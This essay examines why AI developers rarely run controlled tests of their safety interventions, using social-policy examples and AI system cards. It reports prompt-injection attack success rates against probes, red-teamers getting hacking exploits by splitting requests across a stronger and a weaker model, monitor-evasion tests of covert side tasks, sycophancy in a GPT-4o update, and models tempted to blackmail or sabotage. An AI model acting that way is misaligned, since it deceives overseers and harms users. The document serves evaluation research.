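# Why AI developers might avoid controlled experiments on their own safety interventions

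## What a controlled test of a safety intervention is

A *safety intervention* is anything an AI developer adds or changes to reduce harm: a training method, a filter, a monitor, a product limit, or a rule about who gets access. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others train their models to refuse certain requests, filter what users type and what the models answer, watch accounts for misuse, and limit what teenagers can do. OpenAI announced another example, the "safety summary", in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). ChatGPT keeps short notes, for a limited time, about earlier signs of danger in a user's conversations, so that it can respond more carefully to a later request that looks innocent by itself.

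Such a protection works if less harm happens with it than would have happened without it. Nobody can observe both outcomes, because a given month happens only once, with the notes or without them. The usual substitute is a *controlled experiment*, which compares cases that get the intervention with otherwise similar cases that get a different one or none. The cases that don't get the intervention form the *control group*. Medicine and social policy both came to rely on such experiments after long resistance from practitioners.

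According to a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the overall effectiveness of technical safeguards remains uncertain, partly because the field has few shared ways to measure how they perform in the real world.

### The Connecticut speeding crackdown

The easier alternative to a controlled experiment is a *before-and-after comparison*, which means measuring an outcome before and after a change. In *Reforms as Experiments* (1969), the psychologist Donald Campbell criticized a famous example. Connecticut had a record 324 traffic deaths in 1955, and Governor Abraham Ribicoff responded with an unusually severe crackdown on speeding. Deaths fell to 284 in 1956. Ribicoff announced that the state had saved 40 lives, a reduction of 12.3%, and called the program "definitely worthwhile".

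The subtraction is correct, but the crackdown may not account for the difference. Campbell went through the rival explanations, one of which was that something else changed between the two years. For example, 1956 could have been a dry year with fewer accidents in rain and snow, or drivers could have started using seat belts. Campbell did not claim that either happened, but he pointed out that weather records and seat-belt sales would settle the question, which the two death totals could not.

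Ordinary variation could also explain the fall in Connecticut's traffic deaths, which rose and fell from year to year even without a crackdown. The fall from 1955 to 1956 was the largest in the nine years Campbell plotted, but it was only slightly larger than three other falls and smaller than the rises of 1952–53 and 1954–55.

The subtlest problem is *regression to the mean*. Suppose the underlying risk on the roads is the same every year and luck adds or subtracts a few dozen deaths. A record year is then most likely a year of bad luck. Luck does not carry over, so the following year will on average be closer to normal, whatever the governor does. Campbell pointed out that in any series of numbers that fluctuates, even pure noise, the number after the highest point so far is lower on average. The terrible toll of 1955 probably prompted Ribicoff's crackdown, so it began just when deaths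 were likely to fall anyway. Campbell drew the cynical corollary that administrators who need a success, whether or not they have earned one, should start the program in the very worst year and the very worst place.

Campbell and the sociologist H. Laurence Ross compared Connecticut with four similar states. Deaths fell there too between 1955 and 1956, so part of Connecticut's improvement had causes other than the crackdown. But over the next three years Connecticut's death rate kept dropping faster than the others', which persuaded Campbell that the crackdown had some real effect, though less than it first appeared. Before-and-after comparisons often go wrong in this way, by greatly overstating the effect of an intervention that does have one.

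### The same mistake with a chatbot

A hypothetical developer audits a million of its chatbot's replies each month and typically finds about 1,000 harmful ones. The number varies for reasons outside the model, such as exam season, a frightening news story, or a new jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards) that spreads on a forum and then falls out of use. In March the count rises to 1,300. The developer quickly does a round of safety training, April's count is 910, and the company reports that harmful replies have fallen by 30%.

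Now suppose the developer had left a random half of its users on the old version through April, audited a million replies from each half, and found 1,040 harmful replies from the old version. Harmful replies fell by 390 between March and April, but a drop of 260 would have happened even without the new training. The training accounts for the other 130, a reduction of 12.5% against the control group. That may well be worth having, but it is less than half the advertised figure. If the control group's count had also been 910, the estimated effect would have been zero, and the developer could have issued the same press release. A before-and-after comparison can also understate an effect. If harmful requests are rising, an effective protection can look useless because it only holds the count steady.

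OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) includes both live-traffic data and a controlled test. Based partly on the live traffic, OpenAI estimated that its updated model gave undesirable replies 65% to 80% less often than the version released that August, across several kinds of mental-health conversation. It did not describe any group of users who stayed on the August version over the same weeks, and it had also expanded access to crisis hotlines, rerouted some sensitive conversations to safer models and added reminders to take breaks. In the controlled test, OpenAI ran both versions on the same set of more than 1,000 difficult conversations, and an automated grader scored the new version as compliant in 92% of cases and the old one in 27%. Differences between the conversations cannot explain that gap, because both versions faced the same ones. But the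 test does not show which changes to the model mattered or whether users fared any better.

OpenAI also cautioned that its measuring tools keep evolving, so later figures may not be comparable with earlier ones. Campbell described a similar problem in Chicago, where recorded petty larceny rose sharply when Orlando Wilson reorganised the police, because he had also reformed their record-keeping. A developer has the same difficulty if it retrains its model and revises the classifier that counts harmful replies in the same month.

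### Ways to build the comparison

Judith Gueron spent three decades helping to run MDRC, an organisation that conducted large experiments on American welfare programs. In *The Politics and Practice of Social Experiments* (2015), Gueron separates *outcomes* from *impacts*. An outcome is what happened to the people in a program, and the impact is the difference the program made. One MDRC experiment offered young people a year of structured paid work. Roughly two years after entering the study, 62.6% of both the program group and the control group had a job, so the program's estimated impact on employment at that point was zero.

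A control group helps only if it resembles the group that gets the intervention. Suppose a chatbot company offers parental controls and finds that teenagers whose parents turned them on have fewer disturbing conversations. Those parents were probably already paying closer attention. Researchers call this *selection bias*, and measuring more things about the families only partly corrects for it, because the difference that matters may be one nobody measured. *Random assignment* avoids it by letting chance decide who gets the intervention. If the groups are large enough, the intervention is then the only systematic difference between them, and the analysis is little more than subtracting one group's average result from the other's. An experiment of this kind is a *randomised controlled trial*, or RCT.

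*Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two trials on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, each with 100,000 users. The later trial tested an automated safety filter, in which a machine-learning classifier scored English-language posts and comments for toxicity as soon as people wrote them. The filter removed high-scoring posts and comments from the newsfeeds of half the users, while the other half, the control group, saw everything. It cut views of offensive posts by 95% but made no detectable difference to how often people visited the site or how much offensive material they wrote themselves. Without the control group, Nextdoor could have mistaken an unrelated improvement in behaviour that winter for an effect of the filter.

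The *unit of assignment* is whatever is randomly assigned to one version or the other. In the Nextdoor trials it was the user, but it could also be a conversation, an organisation or a whole training run, and the choice limits what a test can show. If OpenAI randomly switched safety summaries on or off for each conversation, it could learn whether the replies got safer but not whether the people did, because the same person would get both versions. Spillovers between people cause a similar problem. *Network Experiments with Edge Treatments and Node Outcomes* (Kuriksha and Hung, 2026) considers a messaging feature, where a user with the feature and a friend without it share a channel that must either have the feature or not. Both users can therefore end up with the feature in some of their channels and not in others, and simply subtracting one group's average from the other's understates the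 effect the feature would have if everybody had it.

Software companies constantly run randomised comparisons called *A/B tests*, in which some live users get version A of a product, others get version B, and the company compares the results. OpenAI tests new ChatGPT models this way on a small number of users, looking at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. It ran one such test before the April 2025 GPT-4o update, which made the model so flattering that the company began to withdraw the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that users in the test seemed to like the new version, but that the test had no adequate signal for sycophancy. Randomisation made the comparison fair but could not make up for the missing measure. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*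 (2026) makes the general point that a randomised trial can show that an AI system improves a particular outcome, even if no one can explain how the model works internally, but cannot show that the outcome was the right one to measure.

A *holdout* is an A/B test that continues after launch. The company releases a feature to nearly everyone but withholds it from a small random share of users so it can keep measuring the feature's effects. For instance, a developer could release a self-harm safeguard to 99% of its users and withhold it from the other 1% for six months. Somebody might object to leaving that 1% without the safeguard.

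In an *ablation*, which needs no users, researchers train or run the same system with one component removed. Anthropic used ablations to study a set of training conversations in which users ask Claude, the company's model, for advice on ethical dilemmas. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) measured how often the resulting models misbehaved in fictional scenarios that tempted them to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. With the full procedure for writing the conversations, the rate was about 1%. It rose to 19% when they left out the last step, in which Claude rewrites each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles. When they instead left out an earlier step that polishes the users' questions, the rate was 2%, a difference within the margin of error. A before-and-after comparison of the whole procedure could not have shown that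 rewriting the answers accounted for most of the improvement and polishing the questions had no detectable effect.

### Danger, test scores and cause

Discussions of AI safety testing often merge the questions of whether a model is dangerous, whether it passes a safety test, and whether an intervention caused its improvement.

Some of the evidence about danger comes from *uplift studies*, experiments that measure how much access to an AI system improves people's performance at a task, such as a novice's attempt at a laboratory procedure. These can be sound RCTs, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers 33 guidelines for running them. But the researchers randomize access to the AI, and everyone with access gets the same safeguards. These studies cannot show what a safeguard contributes unless the researchers add a group whose model lacks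 it.

A safety test yields a score, typically the share of hostile prompts that draw a harmful reply. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that this score depends on the model and also on how the testers tried to provoke harm, how they sampled, what threat they had in mind and what they counted as harmful. The score therefore changes when any of these choices changes, even if the model stays the same.

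Neither kind of evidence establishes cause. A small model that knows no virology will pass a test about dangerous pathogens even with its filter switched off, so passing doesn't show that the filter works. Conversely, a model may remain dangerous even though its filter stops half of its harmful answers. Even when an intervention does cause an improvement, the improvement may be limited to the test score. When Kutasov and colleagues trained models on scenarios much like those in their misbehaviour test, the models did better on that test but no better on separate audits. A developer can study dangers intensively and put every release through safety tests, and still not know which of its protections work.

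### Controlled or randomised, private or published

An RCT is one kind of controlled test, but many others involve no random assignment. Campbell's comparison with four other states was one. Ablations are another, and AI developers have an advantage over governors and doctors here because they can copy what they are testing. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) describes simulated mental-health conversations in which researchers found a chatbot's first seriously worrying reply, replaced it with a safer one, and continued both the altered and original conversations. The two branches still differed five exchanges later. Because the researchers had picked out replies for being extreme, some drift back toward normal was likely anyway, and the unaltered branch shows how much. The branches shared the same history, so random assignment was unnecessary. Live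 users can't be copied, so random assignment matters most for questions about what happens to people. A company might run ablations every week and never withhold a protection from a random share of its users.

A developer might also run randomised tests without disclosing them. Grüning and Katsaros remark that people who build protections for online platforms rely mostly on tests inside their own or other companies, and that most of the public evidence is in corporate blog posts and press interviews with few experimental details. OpenAI has the tools to run such tests. *Vijaye Raji to become CTO of Applications with acquisition of Statsig*, which announced OpenAI's purchase of a firm that makes A/B-testing software, described the firm's platform as already central to how OpenAI released products. Outsiders cannot tell from this how often OpenAI uses the platform to test safeguards.

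Not running a test and not publishing one can suggest different motives. A company that feared embarrassment could test privately and publish only the flattering results. A company that preferred not to know, as Campbell suspected of many administrators, would not run the test at all. Outsiders can't easily tell these companies apart, or distinguish them from one that has sound practical reasons for using another method or one that has run good tests but not yet written them up. How often do AI developers measure the effect of their safety interventions against a proper comparison? When they don't, is it because they can't, because they see no need, or because they would rather not know the answer?

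## What AI developers test now, and what they leave untested

AI developers run controlled tests of some of their protections and publish some of the results. The published tests mostly compare what a model writes with and without the protection, in conversations that researchers wrote or simulated. There is much less evidence about how these protections affect real users.

Developers describe their tests and safeguards in a *system card*, a report published with a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, released on September 1, is especially useful here because both names refer to the same model with different safeguards. Fable is for the general public and has extra safeguards that block dangerous work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos is for vetted customers and has looser ones. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude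 Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the versions that followed in November.

Fable and Mythos run on identical weights, the numbers a model learns in training. If their scores on the same test differ by more than chance would explain, the safeguards caused the difference. Anthropic therefore has a ready-made control group, but uses it much more to test some safeguards than others.

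### Protections that Anthropic switched on and off

The simplest of these protections is the *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions from Anthropic that starts every conversation on claude.ai, its consumer chat service. Some of these instructions are about safety. Businesses that build their own products on Claude through its programming interface, the API, have to write their own instructions. Anthropic ran the same safety tests with and without the claude.ai prompt. Some tests used single requests in seven languages. Others were longer conversations in which another Claude model played the user, following a persona and tactics that policy experts had written.

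| Test of Claude Fable 5.1 | Without the system prompt | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless replies to harmful single requests | 94.67% (± 0.73) | 99.53% (± 0.08) |
| Refusals of innocent single requests | 0% | 0.34% (± 0.06) |
| Appropriate conduct in self-harm conversations | 60% (± 14) | 94% (± 7) |
| Appropriate conduct in child-safety conversations | 84% (± 6) | 100% |
| Appropriate conduct in election conversations | 90% (± 5) | 88% (± 6) |

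With the prompt, harmful replies to single requests fell from 5.33% to 0.47%, but the model refused slightly more harmless requests. Anthropic also published the finding that the prompt made no detectable difference to conversations about elections.

Removing the prompt also revealed a problem that testing the finished product would have missed. On claude.ai, Fable 5.1 gave harmless replies 99.53% of the time and its predecessor, Fable 5, 99.54%. Without the prompt, Fable 5.1 fell to 94.67% and Fable 5 to 96.94%. The newer model was somewhat worse at handling harmful requests, and the prompt made up the difference, so API customers who write no safety instructions of their own are exposed to the decline.

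These comparisons test the prompt only as a whole. Before launch, Anthropic added wording that steers Claude away from describing self-harm as effective, even when the user says it is. The company reports that this partly fixed the problem but gives no figures for the prompt with and without the new wording. The self-harm test was probably too small to measure that difference. With a margin of error of 14 points either way, it can detect the effect of the entire prompt but would easily miss the effect of a sentence or two.

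Anthropic ran a similar comparison for its defences against *prompt injection*, an attack that hides an instruction in something an AI agent will read. For example, an agent asked only to summarise an inbox might obey hidden text in an email telling it to forward private messages. Anthropic's probes check what the agent's tools return and flag apparent instructions before the model acts on them. To test the probes, the security company Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. The attacker succeeded in 9.26% of attempts on Fable 5.1 without the probes and 2.05% with them.

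Gray Swan then built a stronger attacker, which succeeded in 56.87% of attempts without the probes and 12.80% with them. Even with the probes on, it succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios, compared with 38 when they were off. The probes therefore make a single attempt much less likely to succeed but do little to stop someone who can try 200 times. Their benefit also varies by model. Against Claude Sonnet 5 with extended reasoning on, the stronger attacker's success rate fell only from 19.47% to 15.76%. In tests where Fable 5.1 operated a computer through its screen, 2 of 2,800 attacks succeeded whether the probes were on or off, too few to show whether the probes help.

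The same tests suggest that one safeguard may have weakened another. When Fable's cybersecurity filter flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers instead. In the first coding test, Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests that got a valid response. Attacks succeeded in 9.77% of the requests it handled and in none of the 369 that Fable answered. The groups are not strictly comparable, because the requests the filter flagged may have been more dangerous. A cleaner test would repeat the same attacks with the filter off.

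### The filters against hacking

That cybersecurity filter is one of the main differences between Fable and Mythos, so a direct comparison of the two would show what it does. Anthropic published results for Mythos's hacking ability with the safeguards off, but not the matching results for Fable. Mythos 5.1, for example, produced a full working exploit in 245 of 250 trials on known flaws in the Firefox 147 browser. Anthropic concluded that Fable's performance on these tests is nearly identical to that of Opus 4.8, because the filter fired consistently on all of them and passed the work to that older model.

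That inference is reasonable for requests that openly ask for hacking, but real attackers disguise theirs. For disguised requests, Anthropic relies on *red-teaming*, in which testers try to defeat the safeguards. Testers at one outside firm, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests on Fable 5.1 without getting a complete exploit from it alone. In four sessions, they did get one by asking Fable for innocent-looking pieces and having a weaker model do the rest. Anthropic expects that less capable models would do about as well without Fable's help, but it reports no result for a control group in which the weaker model works alone on the same tasks.

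For some safeguards, the only public figure is a pass rate. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a new filter in Fable 5 stopped a particular jailbreak "in over 99% of cases". Alarm over the technique had prompted US export controls. The jailbreak had evidently worked before the filter was added, so the figure is an implicit before-and-after comparison, but it covers only that technique, and attackers can switch to another.

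A perfect score proves less when the harm would be rare anyway. Kaur compares the hypothesis that a model produces harm at a worrying rate *p* with the hypothesis that it does so at a lower, acceptable rate *s*. If *n* independent prompts produce no harm, the odds in favour of the worrying rate are multiplied by ((1 − *p*)/(1 − *s*))ⁿ. For someone who starts out considering the two rates equally likely, a perfect score on 520 prompts gives about 93% confidence in the lower rate if the rates are 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, but only about 56% if they are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000.

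Kaur applies the same formula to red-teaming, where *p* and *s* become the chances that the testers would break an unsafe system and a safe one. If those chances are 90% and 10%, a single failed attempt divides the odds that the system is unsafe by nine. If they are 90% and 85%, it divides them by only 1.5. Failure is therefore strong evidence only when the testers would probably have succeeded against a worse-protected system. A developer could check this with a control run, giving the same testers the same number of hours with the filter off. Mythos's results on Firefox suggest that the testers would often succeed without the filter, so their failure against Fable is probably good evidence, but a control run would measure how strong it is.

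Anthropic did measure how much the safeguards reduced performance for its customers. The blogger paddo (2026) points out in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that the company listed Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in the same benchmark table. Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because the cybersecurity safeguards interfered with tasks unrelated to hacking. The comparison may be cleaner for lost performance than for security benefits because benchmark points are easier to count than prevented attacks.

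### Experiments on safety training

Safety training is harder to switch off than a filter because it changes the model's weights. But Anthropic keeps a "helpful-only" version of its models, with reduced training against harmful behaviour, to find out what a model could do if it didn't refuse. In one test, the model had to run a campaign on simulated social media to reduce turnout for a political candidate. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 had a median score of 29.5 out of 32, while the fully trained version refused. Anthropic was measuring the hazard, but comparing the two versions is also a rough controlled test of the training. It shows that the training as a whole makes a large difference to how the model responds to an undisguised request of this kind, but not which parts of the training matter or what would happen if the request were better disguised.

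Kutasov and colleagues' ablations do separate the effects of the parts, but only on older Claude models. In another Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents try to reduce ten measurable failures, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

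Both projects tested remedies against alternatives and counted the failures, as critics of safety research often ask. But a remedy that works on a small or older model may do less for a new flagship, whose other training may already prevent the same failures or may interfere with the remedy. A developer could check this directly by training the flagship a second time without the remedy. A less direct check would be to apply the remedy to one of two copies late in training and compare them, though this would test only that stage of training.

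### Comparing a new model with the last one

More often, developers compare a new model with its predecessor. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote that the model responded more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests drawn from real use and red-teaming, and refused fewer harmless ones. It added that Astra applied age-appropriate limits more consistently for users under 18.

Such a comparison is better than Governor Ribicoff's because a developer can give both models the same requests, while Connecticut could not repeat 1955 with the crackdown in place. But two generations of a model differ in many ways at once. Astra could be safer because of a new safety method or because it is better at working out what a user intends. The reason may not matter to customers deciding whether to upgrade, but it should matter to the developer, which has to decide which safety methods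 to keep for the next model. Consistent replies to teenagers on a test also do not show that real teenagers come to less harm, or that the system correctly identifies who is a teenager.

Anthropic's main test of Claude's conduct, an automated audit, has the same limitation. In that audit, Mythos 5.1 misbehaved slightly more than Opus 5 and less than Mythos 5 or Sonnet 5. The ranking is useful for deciding whether to release a model, but it does not explain why one model behaved better than another.

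OpenAI has acknowledged part of the difficulty. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it added a warning that not observing failures does not show that the model is reliable in other settings. It also clarified which alignment tests it had built after training the model. The timing matters because training on scenarios close to a test can raise the score on that test alone, as Kutasov and colleagues found.

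Monitoring is especially awkward to test because the monitor often changes along with the model. Anthropic uses one Claude model to review the actions of others, and it recently upgraded the reviewer from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8. Its LinuxArena test measures how often a model can complete a covert side task without being detected by the reviewer. Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, succeeded against the old reviewer 15% of the time. Mythos 5.1 succeeded against the new one 22% of the time with extended reasoning off and 13.9% with it on. These figures suggest that oversight has roughly kept pace with the models, but Anthropic would have to run Mythos 5.1 against both reviewers to learn what the upgrade contributed.

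Developers can also test a safeguard by replaying a past incident. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI discussed an earlier incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Based on retrospective testing, it said it believed its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the incident. A replay can be a sound experiment if researchers run it many times both with and without the safeguard. AI agents can behave differently from run to run, so a rare failure may not recur even without the safeguard. If researchers replay the incident only with the safeguard on, they may credit the safeguard for regression to the mean.

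### Trials that measure the hazard

AI safety researchers know how to run randomised trials with human participants. The best-known of these trials are uplift studies. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 experts who had experience of running them. The interviews covered 16 studies, six of them mainly about biology. In 15 of the studies, some participants were randomly given access to a language model and compared with a control group. The studies ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110.

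Researchers running these trials aim to hold safeguards constant. Paskov and colleagues list a mid-study change in safety filters as one threat to validity, because participants no longer all get the same treatment. To test safeguards, researchers would instead change the filters deliberately, as the treatment.

Developers do not always use a control group, even when they measure hazards. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which teams used Claude Mythos 5.2 on difficult scientific problems. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days. In a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. They may well be right, but they were guessing how they would have managed without the model. Giving the same problems to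 similar scientists without the model would measure how much it helped.

### What happens to real users

OpenAI ran an A/B test before releasing the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025. The test used random assignment but did not adequately measure the harm. In October 2025, OpenAI published figures on sensitive conversations that did measure harm in live traffic, but it reported no control group. A trial that combined random assignment with a measure of harm in live traffic would be fairly good.

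Some protections for users would be easy to test in a controlled experiment. A company could show reminders to take a break to a random half of its users and compare how long each half keeps chatting and how often they return late at night. Crisis replies are harder to test because the company cannot see what happens after the user closes the app. It could count how many people open a link to a hotline, which is useful but does not measure suicides. Parents decide whether to turn on parental controls, but a company could invite a random selection of parents to do so and then compare all the invited families with all the others.

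The Nextdoor trials show that a platform can test a safety filter on live users and publish the result. Anthropic and OpenAI have published weaker evidence on these protections. Anthropic's self-harm figures come from simulated conversations, and neither those nor OpenAI's figures measure whether the protection helped distressed people.

How often developers run controlled comparisons depends on what they are testing. They fairly often compare results with and without a protection that they can switch on and off around a copy of a model, such as a system prompt or a probe, and they do the same for training methods on small or older models. They less often test the individual parts of a finished flagship model this way, relying mostly on red-teaming and comparisons with the previous model. Anthropic and OpenAI have published little evidence from randomised tests of protections aimed at live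 users, and outsiders cannot tell how many they run privately.

A lack of published studies is weak evidence that developers aren't running them. Paskov and colleagues heard about three uplift studies that nobody expected to publish, for commercial or security reasons. Only one person from industry agreed to an interview despite repeated requests, which they attribute to limits on disclosure rather than a lack of interest. Two companies also can't represent all developers. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve that had published policies for evaluating and reducing severe risks, including Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

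The public results suggest that developers don't avoid every test that might embarrass them. Anthropic published results showing that a system prompt did nothing for election conversations, that a new model without the prompt was worse than its predecessor, and that a persistent attacker could nearly always beat the probes it tested. But these weaknesses all appeared in simulations, before anyone could say that a particular customer had been hurt. A trial among live users could show that a protection the company had already advertised was not helping them, and the company would have to withhold that protection from some users to run the trial.

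## How a test can cost an organisation support

A company that has advertised a protection has more to lose from a trial than one that has only promised to look for something that works. Campbell described the same problem in government. Politicians and officials usually present a reform as if it were certain to succeed. But real improvements are hard to make with the resources reformers usually get, so an honest test will often disappoint, and opponents can use the result against them. Campbell thought most administrators wisely preferred evaluations whose results they could control.

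Campbell saw a second danger in the records that a proper test requires. Records that show whether a program works can also show that its managers are wasteful or dishonest, and he expected officials to sabotage any measurement that threatened them personally. He therefore wanted evaluators to stop judging individual administrators and compare only the policies available to them.

His main remedy was to change what reformers promise. A governor can say that the problem is serious, that the state will try Policy A for five years, and that it will move to Policy B if nothing improves. The governor can then stay in office after a bad result, because the promise was to keep working on the problem. OpenAI could do the same with its safety summaries by announcing that it wants fewer dangerous replies to people in crisis, naming the method it would try next, and setting a date for deciding whether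 to switch.

Campbell also offered mock advice to "trapped administrators", who had committed themselves to one answer and could not risk a fair test. They could collect testimonials from grateful participants and exploit selection bias by comparing people who finished a training program with people who dropped out.

### The advocate's choice

The economist Lant Pritchett, who had spent a dozen years at the World Bank, turned this kind of reasoning into a formal model in *It pays to be ignorant* (2002), to explain why rigorous evaluations of public programs are so scarce. The model's main actor is an advocate who believes in a program and wants it to get as much money as possible.

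The advocate has to win over three audiences. Core supporters will back the program even if its benefits are modest, because they care about the cause or stand to gain from it, for instance through a delivery contract. The middle group, roughly the general public, has to give up some of its own money and wants more in return. The sceptics are economists who demand large benefits and accept only a rigorous trial as proof.

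If the advocate has enough money to start, they can either pay for a rigorous trial or run a small pilot and promote it. Suppose the program aims to keep children in school. Core supporters will give $2 million whatever happens. The middle group will give $10 million if it believes the program cuts the dropout rate by at least 20%, and the sceptics will give another $3 million if a trial shows a cut of at least 30%. A good campaign persuades the middle group but never the sceptics.

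| True cut in the dropout rate | Money raised after a trial | Money raised after promotion |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2 million | $12 million |
| 25% | $12 million | $12 million |
| 35% | $15 million | $12 million |

In this example, a trial pays only if the program is outstanding. An advocate whose program achieves a 25% cut has no bad result to hide, but a trial would cost money and bring in no extra funding. The advocate also has to decide whether to run a trial before knowing the true effect. In Pritchett's model, rigorous evaluation makes sense for very effective programs such as vaccination or PROGRESA, a Mexican program that pays poor families to send their children to school and to clinics.

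The choice also depends on how large an effect the middle group requires before it will pay. If the public in the example wanted a 30% cut, a trial of the 25% program would raise only $2 million. When the public requires a large effect, few programs can meet its standard in a fair test, so nearly every advocate does better by spending the evaluation money on promotion.

Rival advocates tend to keep quiet about each other's failures and agree in public that aid is good and the world needs more of it. An advocate with strong results who tried to win money by publicising a competitor's poor ones would risk retaliation. A review in Times Higher Education likened this behaviour to log-rolling, the trading of favours between politicians, with donors informally agreeing not to test each other's programs.

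Pritchett's advocates succeed partly because the public believes exaggerated claims. Duflo and Kremer (2003) offered an explanation that holds even if the public isn't gullible. Advocates show officials the highest estimates they can find, opponents show the lowest, and officials know this, so they discount every estimate. If an advocate's study shows a 100% rate of return, an official might assume that the true figure is 10%. A randomised trial leaves less room for exaggeration and might give an accurate figure of 25%. An official who can't tell good studies from bad ones will discount that figure too, and fund the rival who claims 100%.

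A customer choosing between chatbots could make the same mistake. The hypothetical developer found a 12.5% cut in harmful replies against a control group, but it could have advertised the 30% fall from its before-and-after comparison instead. If its competitors advertise before-and-after figures, the more careful measurement makes its product look worse.

### How a fair test can lose a vote

Testing can reduce support even if everyone is rational and nobody exaggerates. Suppose a company's leaders and the safety team that built a new safeguard both give it a 70% chance of working, and the leaders approve any safeguard with at least a 60% chance. Without a test, they will approve it. If the team runs a perfect test and shows them the result, there is a 30% chance that the safeguard fails and they reject it, so the test lowers its chance of approval from 100% to 70%.

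A test helps a safeguard that starts at 40%. The leaders refuse it without a test, but a perfect test gives it a 40% chance of approval. If the starting belief is *p*, a perfect test lowers the chance of approval by 1 − *p* when *p* is above the threshold and raises it by *p* when *p* is below. The team therefore risks most when belief is just above the threshold. At 60%, a test lowers the chance of approval by 40 points, and at 95% by only five. A team with a highly trusted safeguard risks little by testing it but has no approval to gain, so even a small cost or delay may deter the team.

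The threshold causes the expected loss of support. Suppose instead that support rises in proportion to belief, so that the team gets ten engineers if its safeguard certainly works, seven if the chance is 70%, and none if it certainly doesn't. At 70%, a perfect test gives the team a 70% chance of ten engineers and a 30% chance of none. That averages seven, the same as without the test, because the average belief after a fair test equals the belief before it. But if a 70% belief had already earned the team nine engineers, testing would lower the expected number by two, and if it had earned only four, testing would raise it by three.

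*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) analyses how someone should choose a test to influence a decision. In its example, a prosecutor decides what investigation to run and must report the result honestly. The judge initially thinks there is a 30% chance the defendant is guilty, and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The judge always acquits without an investigation and convicts 30% of the time after a perfect one.

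The prosecutor can win more convictions with a less informative investigation. The best one for the prosecutor indicates guilt for every guilty defendant and for three out of seven innocent ones. It then indicates guilt 60% of the time, and half of those defendants are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict them all. The judge convicts twice as often as after a perfect investigation. Kamenica (2019) stresses that the audience in such models, here the judge, understands where its information comes from and responds rationally.

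The same calculation applies to the safeguard that starts at 40% and needs 60%. With the test that gives the team the best chance of approval, a working safeguard always passes and a useless one passes four times in nine. The leaders then approve the safeguard two-thirds of the time, compared with 40% after a perfect test. A team with a doubted safeguard therefore has reason to prefer an easy test, such as a few hours of red-teaming by inexperienced testers, to either a perfect test or no test. The safeguard that starts at 70% is certain to be approved without a test, so no test can improve its chances.

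Boleslavsky, Carlin and Cotton (2019), in *Disincentive Effects of Evaluation*, found a similar preference in a model of people competing to get their projects funded. The designers chose less rigorous tests than the funders wanted, even though testing was free. Requiring a perfect test of every project could also lead designers to put in less effort, leaving fewer good projects. When there are no tests, funders choose by the quality of the design, so a slightly better design can win outright. A better design helps less under perfect tests, because funders then choose by whether the project is valuable, and the design only improves the odds of that. The drop in effort depends on funders being able to judge the design beforehand. Outsiders can rarely inspect an AI developer's safeguards that closely, so this finding is a weak reason to exempt developers from testing.

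In the simple example, the team and the leaders start with the same belief. *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) studies what happens when they don't. If the leaders think the safeguard has a 70% chance of working but the team thinks it has a 95% chance, the team sees only a 5% risk that a test would lose it the leaders' approval. If the team privately thinks the chance is 50%, it sees a 50% risk. A refusal to test may therefore reveal the team's doubts and should make alert leaders suspicious, so avoiding a test is safest when nobody notices that it is missing.

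### Learning in time to change course

A safety team presumably wants its safeguard to prevent harm as well as win approval. If the safeguard doesn't work, a test may reveal this while there is still time to replace it. Let *A* be the value the team places on keeping approval, *B* the value it places on having a protection that works, *q* the chance that the replacement works, and *c* the cost of the test. For a safeguard that already has approval, a perfect test is worth

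(1 − *p*)(*qB* − *A*) − *c*.

The first factor is the chance that the safeguard fails, because the test changes nothing if it works. When a test shows that the safeguard fails, the team loses *A* but has a chance *q* of gaining *B*. With a 50% chance that the replacement works, testing is worthwhile only if the team values a working protection more than twice as highly as approval, with enough left over to cover the cost of the test. If the safeguard itself has a 70% chance of working, testing and switching raise the chance of ending up with a working protection from 70% to 85%, but a team that cared mainly about its budget might still refuse to test.

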